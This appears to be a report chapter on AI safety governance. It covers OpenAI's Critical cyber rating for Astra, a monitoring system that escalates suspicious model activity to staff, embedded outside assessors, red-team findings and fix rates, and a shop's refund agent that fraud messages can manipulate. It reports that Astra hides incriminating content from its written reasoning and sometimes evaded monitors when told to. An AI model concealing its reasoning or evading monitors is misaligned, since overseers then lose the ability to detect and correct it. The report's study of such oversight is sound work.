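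The rule that development must halt also had less effect than it might seem. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls throughout August, then announced the Critical rating and its approval of the safeguards on the same day. There was therefore no publicly announced period in which Astra was officially Critical and development had stopped. The rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so this is defensible, but it means that a company that can finish the safeguards before making the rating official will rarely have to halt.

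The rating took some judgement. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Irregular, the red-teaming company, also saw Astra succeed against real software, but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems but doesn't specify how many. OpenAI chose the stricter reading and lost time as a result, although a Critical rating may appeal to customers who want a powerful model for defence.

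Later evidence supports that choice. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, although the designers had not planted a way in. An older OpenAI model never broke in. The institute concluded that the results supported the Critical rating. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model's successful runs had a median cost of $168.

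AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no defenders were trying to stop them. The test therefore measured what the models can do, which is what the threshold covers. It doesn't show how often criminals could get the public version to do the same, so a company that wanted that number for its risk register would still have to guess.

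### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which cheap detectors check the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can access. For the most serious alerts, the system calls staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

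OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored inference (running a model, as opposed to training it). If a developer spent $10 million running models in monitored tests, monitoring would add about $2 million. The 20% applies only to monitored inference, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's total computing power that goes to safety. The company notes that the cost varies a good deal between workloads.

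OpenAI later added similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". This spending may buy less protection in future because, according to the same document, Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions. As long as that remains true, it matters more than Astra's ability to evade monitors.

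Other costs never appear as safety spending. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $30 million a week. A two-week delay costs it $60 million, far more than many safety teams cost, but the loss will appear in its accounts only as lower sales. OpenAI also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and it first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, so some customers may have gone elsewhere.

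The 20% for monitoring is an estimate of what one safeguard adds to running costs, and it doesn't fulfil OpenAI's earlier pledge of the same percentage. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after both its leaders had resigned.

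Staffing is just as hard to measure from outside. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July, just before the Astra results, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is putting more computing power into understanding how its models reason.

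OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September mention "great cost and delays" to research, but they don't give the total cost of the safeguards in dollars, the number of safety staff or the share of computing power used for safeguards. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the company's resources the safeguards took or compare OpenAI with its rivals.

### Inspectors inside the building

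Outside testers usually see a model late and briefly. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AISI examined whether the model could evade monitoring but couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent. AISI said limited time had made its analysis less thorough.

Two arrangements announced in autumn 2026 could help with this. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

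Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners work for government agencies that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR's main power is to publish. That power could still affect budgets, because a manager has a better argument for funding promised safeguards on time when an outsider can see whether the company finished them.

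### A company that writes its own rule can rewrite it

Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already complained that for misuse safeguards it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". If the company sets that level itself, it can always conclude that its safeguards are sufficient. The commentary also said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high, but OpenAI announced that a model had met it less than 17 months after publishing the threshold.

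Anthropic also revises its policy often, moving from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 by July. Anthropic (2026) said the February rewrite was meant to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. It also calls the policy voluntary, and a voluntary promise to pause is most valuable to the public when keeping it would most hurt the company's business.

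A developer can revise its safety framework often without weakening it. A threshold written in 2023 for models that could barely operate a computer would be a poor guide today. OpenAI's changes since the summer have mostly added duties. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. But the company was still working on the framework that would make this a rule.

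Developers respond to the charge about competition by saying that no company can solve the problem alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives and make them easier to monitor. They argue that if one careful company stops, a less careful one may take its customers. This argument is plausible, but it supports much of the critics' case, because it implies that a company may not keep to its own threshold when a rival ignores it.

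Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its training in August, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. This is mildly encouraging because competition didn't prevent a two-week delay, at least after an embarrassing incident. Nobody knows whether a developer would accept a six-month delay because of a test result alone.

### A threshold for the refund agent

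The shop could borrow the method even though it doesn't need a policy on biological weapons. OpenAI can't easily remove a dangerous skill from a model, but the shop decides what its agent may do, so it can tie the threshold to a permission and withdraw that permission in a minute.

The shop might bar any agent from issuing refunds until it has faced 299 independent fraud attempts without paying out. As with the earlier test, passing would show with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. The shop wouldn't need to estimate how many fraudsters will try, the number it knew least about.

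A pass mark strict enough to reject most unsafe agents will also reject some acceptable ones. An agent that pays out on 1% of attempts has only a 5% chance of passing, which is what the shop wants. But an agent that pays out on 0.1% of attempts, which might be acceptable, would still fail about a quarter of the time. The shop could reduce this problem by using a shorter test when less money is at stake. For refunds of up to $20, it might require only 59 clean attempts, enough to show that the agent pays out on fewer than 5% of attempts, and keep the longer test for refunds of up to $200.

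The test also needs a rule about retakes. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, so the project team could get a pass just by repeating the test. The team should have to fix something before each retake and report every result. If the model changes, the agent should lose its permission until it passes again.

Someone will eventually ask for an exception, probably the week before a sale. The shop should decide beforehand who can grant one, how long it can last and the total refunds it can cover. A manager whose project is late shouldn't be able to grant it. If the project's budget pays for the test and any repairs, a manager who finds them too expensive can still launch an agent that answers questions and leaves refunds to staff.

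## Do test findings and incidents change what organisations do?

A red team's report makes a company safer only if the company pays to fix the problems it identifies. People who sell this testing expect concrete findings to secure that funding, and companies seem willing to pay even before anything goes wrong. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), 85% of organisations planned to raise security spending after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in a cyberattack, compared with 64% after suffering a breach. IBM concludes that organisations are starting to act on future risk "rather than waiting for an incident".

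The Ponemon Institute got the two figures by asking different questions. The 64% comes from its main study of 602 breached organisations, and the 85% from a follow-up in May 2026, which 456 of the same organisations answered. Of those 456, 356 had heard the recent reports about models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

IBM doesn't say whether the 85% is a share of all 456 organisations that answered the follow-up or only of the 356 that had heard the news, but it is almost certainly the 356. Otherwise, about 388 organisations would be planning to spend more because of news that only 356 had heard. If the base is 356, about 303 organisations had such plans. That is 66% of all 456, which is close to 64%. Most of the difference between 64% and 85% may therefore come from leaving out the 100 organisations that hadn't heard the news.

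Every organisation in the follow-up had already suffered a breach, so the 85% doesn't measure what companies do before their first incident. A company that decided in January to spend more because of its own breach could truthfully answer yes again in May.

Both figures measure intentions, and in the IANS survey more than half of US security budgets were flat or shrinking. The follow-up also concerned AI-enabled attacks, which three-quarters of organisations said were making them rethink how they used AI agents in their own security work. None of these plans would require a company to test the AI systems it deploys elsewhere, such as a customer-service chatbot.

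### After an incident reaches the board

In a later IBM survey about companies' own AI, 80% of executives said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or most senior managers in the past year (*Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite*, 2026). Of those organisations, 40% had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response, which is 32% of the whole sample. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports that the survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

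IBM's survey counted agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions by AI and security breaches. It therefore includes AI failures, which studies of data breaches mostly leave out, but it gives an agent failure the same weight as a stolen customer database. The respondents were executives, so some incidents may have "reached" senior management only because the person answering had heard about them. This would help to explain a figure as high as 80%.

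The 40% figure is a poor measure of repairs. Nordqvist points out that a company with an unchanged policy may still have trained its staff or altered its software. If the shop's agent paid an improper refund, the shop could make the payment system check for returned goods without changing its AI policy. Another company could rewrite its policy but leave its agent's permissions unchanged.

Other answers suggest why a repair might stall. Nearly all the executives (98%) said their organisation had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was responsible for harm done by an AI agent, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. Only 37% said their organisation had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in its AI governance. Without one, a manager asking for repair money after an incident may have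 no agreed figure to cite.

Fifty-six percent of executives said their company would carry on within agreed risk limits when it wanted to deploy AI faster than its rules allowed for, and 33% said it would wait. Carrying on is reasonable if the limits are real, such as a cap on the refunds an agent can issue in a day. It is less reasonable for AI that the company can't see into, and 54% admitted gaps in their governance of suppliers' and partners' AI systems.

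Legal deadlines are more clearly linked to spending. In the EU, 41% of executives said they were speeding up investment in AI governance before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. In the UK, executives most often cited their industry regulator's expectations as the reason for such investment (27%). IBM sells AI and consulting services, so it gains if companies think their governance is inadequate. Executives may also prefer crediting a new law to admitting that an accident prompted the spending.

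### What happens to a red team's findings

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. Most worked at technology companies or universities, and more than half had under a year of experience. The researchers identified three ways an organisation can make its own red team less useful.

The study uses the term "organisational resistance" for cases where a test uncovers a serious flaw and the organisation refuses to make the large changes needed to fix it. One interviewee worked for an outside red team that tested weather-prediction software. The team got in through a back door, paused the sensors connected to the AI system and produced reports of invented weather disasters with entertaining details. The leaders liked the reports at first and thought they might work as social media promotion, but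 later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The tester said that the defenders had no way to fix the flaw and that the leaders wanted the defenders to win.

The demonstration was about as concrete as it could be, and the leaders seem to have taken it that way. They may have stopped the test because they understood how much work it implied.

Late testing makes this reaction more likely. Red teaming often began only after the software was finished, and sometimes just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is expensive and could delay the launch. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. The testers may also be too junior to object. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

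"Organisational inertia" means that testers find few problems in an unsafe system because of how the organisation runs the test. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in the training process, where the developers have prepared their defences. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot was told to avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. But an ordinary troublemaker will find published attacks first, so checking them seems worth a few minutes.

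Ren and colleagues call the third problem "organisational mediocracy". The organisation finds harms and is willing to act, but it fixes only the worst ones, to stay out of trouble with regulators. An engineer at an online retailer said the company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". At a social media company, four people divided up a list of sensitive keywords and checked whether a bot that writes comments used any of them. The bot could pass this test by avoiding the listed words, even if it told users false things.

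Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are, particularly since some interviewees recruited others. Nearly all the accounts come from the testers' side, and the managers might have explained their decisions differently. The researchers also left out testers whose work didn't involve harm to users, such as two who tested AI in textile factories. Still, the interviews are evidence that organisations don't always fix a problem just because testers have clearly identified it.

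Outside pressure may help get organisations to act on test findings. A tester of an app for trying on make-up and clothes said that early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements for release, which the company could not waive. The testers still had difficulty there, and joked that they and the product director were always on opposing sides.

### Security theatre

Feffer and colleagues (2024) ask in the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether the practice is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them. Ren and colleagues summarise the paper as saying that red teaming lacks clear guidelines and reporting standards, and that organisations should define its goals, test against realistic threats and plan concrete follow-up.

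Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, give more specific steps for the follow-up. They want organisations to track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problems. Without these steps, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They also think that most testing focuses too much on the model and starts too late. They would start testing before anything is built, by asking whether the product needs AI at all. The shop's testers could have asked at that stage whether the agent needed the power to issue refunds. Removing that power costs nothing during planning, but once the product is finished it might mean rebuilding the customer-service department.

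Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation needn't fix every risk its testers find. A company with unrepaired flaws may therefore be using its red team properly, if somebody with the authority to accept each risk has done so and written down why. If the report was filed and nobody decided anything, the company paid for testing that was only for show.

### How many AI findings get fixed?

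The available repair figures all come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests, covering five years and nearly 3,000 organisations. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws that testers found in AI and language-model applications, up from 21% a year earlier but the lowest share for any type of test.

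SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) provides the comparison with conventional software for the first year, and Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) provides it for the second.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI findings fixed | 21% | 38% |
| API findings fixed | Over 75% | 77% |
| Usual time to fix a serious AI finding | 19 days | 36 days |

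In the second year, customers fixed findings in APIs about twice as often as findings in AI applications, down from more than three times as often in the first. Cobalt says that two serious AI flaws remain open for every one that a customer fixes, but its reported fix rate of 38.4% means that about 1.6 remain open for every one fixed.

Cyentia Institute also reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. This is not comparable with the 38%, because a figure for the typical organisation can differ greatly from a figure for all findings together. If nine companies have ten flaws each and fix nine of them, while a tenth company has 100 flaws and fixes ten, the typical company has fixed 90% of its flaws, but 48% of all flaws are fixed.

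Part of the gap between AI and other software may come from the age of the findings. Cobalt began testing language models only in 2022 and has presumably done more each year, so its AI findings are probably newer on average. A flaw that testers reported last week counts as unfixed even if an engineer is already working on it. This could also explain some of the improvement since 2025, as companies had time to fix older findings.

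Cobalt argues that the rise in fix times from 19 to 36 days is a good sign, because customers used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on the hard ones. For example, a company could fix two of its ten flaws one year, in 19 days each, and four of ten the next, two in 19 days and two in 53. Its average would rise to 36 days, although it fixed twice as many flaws and was no slower with the easy ones. Cobalt calls the first figure a mean and the second a median, so they may not be directly comparable. SC Media gives a median of 37 days for serious flaws of all kinds in 2024, which suggests that AI flaws now take about as long as others when companies fix them at all.

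Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) recommends the half-life of findings as a better measure than average repair time. The half-life is roughly the time a company takes to fix half of its findings, and it accounts for those still open. For high-risk findings of every kind, it was 10 days at the best companies and 249 days at the slowest tenth. A CISO who reported only the average repair time could make a company in the slowest group look quick if it fixed a few simple flaws promptly.

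### Why the rest stay open

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, says that flaws go unfixed mostly because security staff often can't fix problems inside a language model directly. A company that rents its model from a supplier has to wait for a new version, which may have different flaws.

This can't be the whole explanation. According to Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), the most common finding in tests of AI applications in 2024 was SQL injection, at 19.4%, and a company can't blame its model supplier for that. In this attack, someone gets a program to run database commands by entering them as text. Another 9.7% of findings were stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a page that other people will open. Both are old problems in ordinary web software,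 and developers know how to prevent them. The percentages cover findings of every severity, so they don't show how many of the serious unfixed flaws were of this kind.

Even when the fault is in the model, the customer can often limit the damage. The shop can't stop manipulative messages from misleading its agent, but it can set up the payment system to check the agent's output before acting on it. Ollmann similarly advises companies to restrict what data a flawed model can reach. It isn't clear how the repair figures count such cases. A tester who retried the original message might find that it still misled the model and leave the finding open.

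Cobalt gives several other reasons: too few people who understand AI security, security teams that join a project late, budgets that lag behind adoption, and rules that were still taking shape in early 2025. It also says that many companies in practice accept the risk because they would rather launch. That will be the right decision for some flaws. A flaw that testers rate "high", for example, needn't be a priority if the assistant it affects can read only the canteen menu.

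Senior executives may not know how many security findings remain unfixed. Cyentia Institute also reports a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, in which 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of practitioners. Some of the difference could come from how strictly people read "consistently". But a board that believes repairs are on time has little reason to pay for more engineers, even if the original findings were alarming.

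### Does testing bring in money?

None of these studies compares the security budgets of companies that red-team their AI with those of companies that don't. The claim that red teaming leads to funding therefore rests on testimony, such as the Scale AI specialist's remark that live exercises made threats concrete for politicians. The testimony that Ren and colleagues collected often suggests that red teaming doesn't lead to funding.

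Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) claims instead that the companies which fix serious AI findings fastest "don't have bigger budgets" but are better organised, though it gives no budget figures. It says these companies fix critical AI findings 4.5 times faster than their peers. This seems to be based on a result that Cyentia Institute reports more carefully, that organisations with a continuous testing programme were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings of any kind within three days. Cobalt sells continuous testing, and a company with plenty of good engineers might both test continuously and repair quickly.

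In the same year's survey, a third of organisations reported significant growth in their security budgets and half reported small increases. Cobalt interprets this as leaders paying for penetration testing. But budgets could have grown for many other reasons, and the survey had no comparison group of companies that did no testing, so we can't tell how much the tests contributed.

A large company could test fairly cheaply whether findings lead it to spend more on repairs. Suppose a bank has 40 AI projects and enough testers for 20 of them in the first half of the year. It could choose at random which go first, then compare what the two groups had spent on repairs by July, before the second group's tests began. Every project would still be tested. Another company with different managers might get a different result.

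### What a good demonstration leaves out

A successful demonstration could still lead an organisation to spend money on the wrong problem. Suppose the shop's red team shows the board how a single message gets a $200 refund for a jacket that nobody returned, and the directors want it fixed. If only twenty casual cheats a year try the trick, it costs the shop about $240 a year. The same agent's wrong answers about returns cost about $36,000 a year, or 150 times as much, but they are harder to demonstrate because only about one answer in two hundred is wrong.

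If organised fraudsters took up the trick, the refund flaw could cost $300,000 a year, and fixing it would deserve the money first. The demonstration would look the same whether or not they did, so the directors can't tell from it which case they face.

Security tests tend to miss errors of this kind. In the survey for Cobalt's 2025 report, 40% of respondents listed "inaccurate data" among their main worries about AI. In the tests, the closest category, "overreliance", made up only 2.4% of findings. The testers were looking for ways to break in, so the low figure is little evidence of how often the systems were wrong. A board that saw only the test reports could easily conclude that false answers were a minor problem.

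The board may already be more worried about attacks than about false answers. Among senior leaders, 76% were worried about attacks involving generative AI, compared with 68% of practitioners and managers, but only 36% were worried about inaccurate data, compared with 45%. Only 18% of all respondents picked "hallucination", a separate option in the same question, although it is much the same problem as inaccurate data. A CISO who wants money to reduce false answers would probably do better to describe them as inaccurate than as hallucinations.

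There are some practical ways to correct for the pull of a good demonstration, although none of these studies tested whether they change spending.

A company can draw up a list of harms and choose its tests from it. Once the head of customer service has added wrong answers to the list, a test report that covers only fraud is visibly incomplete. But Ren and colleagues found that lists can also narrow a test. The keyword checkers at the social media company discussed only the words assigned to them. Developers who see the list in advance can also strengthen the points on it and neglect the rest. The company should therefore let testers go beyond the list and keep adding to it from customers' complaints. One interviewee's company surveyed its users and found that older people who had received false information from the technology were unlikely to trust it again, which attempts to break into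 the system would not have revealed.

Testers can also report the attacks that failed. The board would then learn that the refund message failed 47 times out of 50, and that every attempt to obtain another customer's address failed, so preventing address leaks may not need money this year. A manager could abuse this by having the testers add 950 messages that no fraudster would bother to send, which would lower the success rate from 6% to 0.3%. Testers should therefore decide which attacks to include before they see any results.

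Finally, the company can agree before the test who will pay for repairs. The shop's managers might decide that if the attack works at least twice in 50 trials, the agent's project budget will pay $90,000 for the warehouse check. Nobody then has to argue about money in the week before the launch, when resistance is likely to be strongest. But this arrangement also gives the project manager a reason to want an easy test, so the red team should report to somebody else. The shop could pay from a central fund instead, but then the project team would have less reason to build the agent carefully.

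Some harms develop too slowly for any of this to catch. An employee who approves the agent's unusual refunds may check each one in the first month and hardly read them by the tenth month, and a one-week test in the spring won't show the decline. To detect it, the shop would have to add a few false requests to the queue throughout the year and count how many the employee approved.
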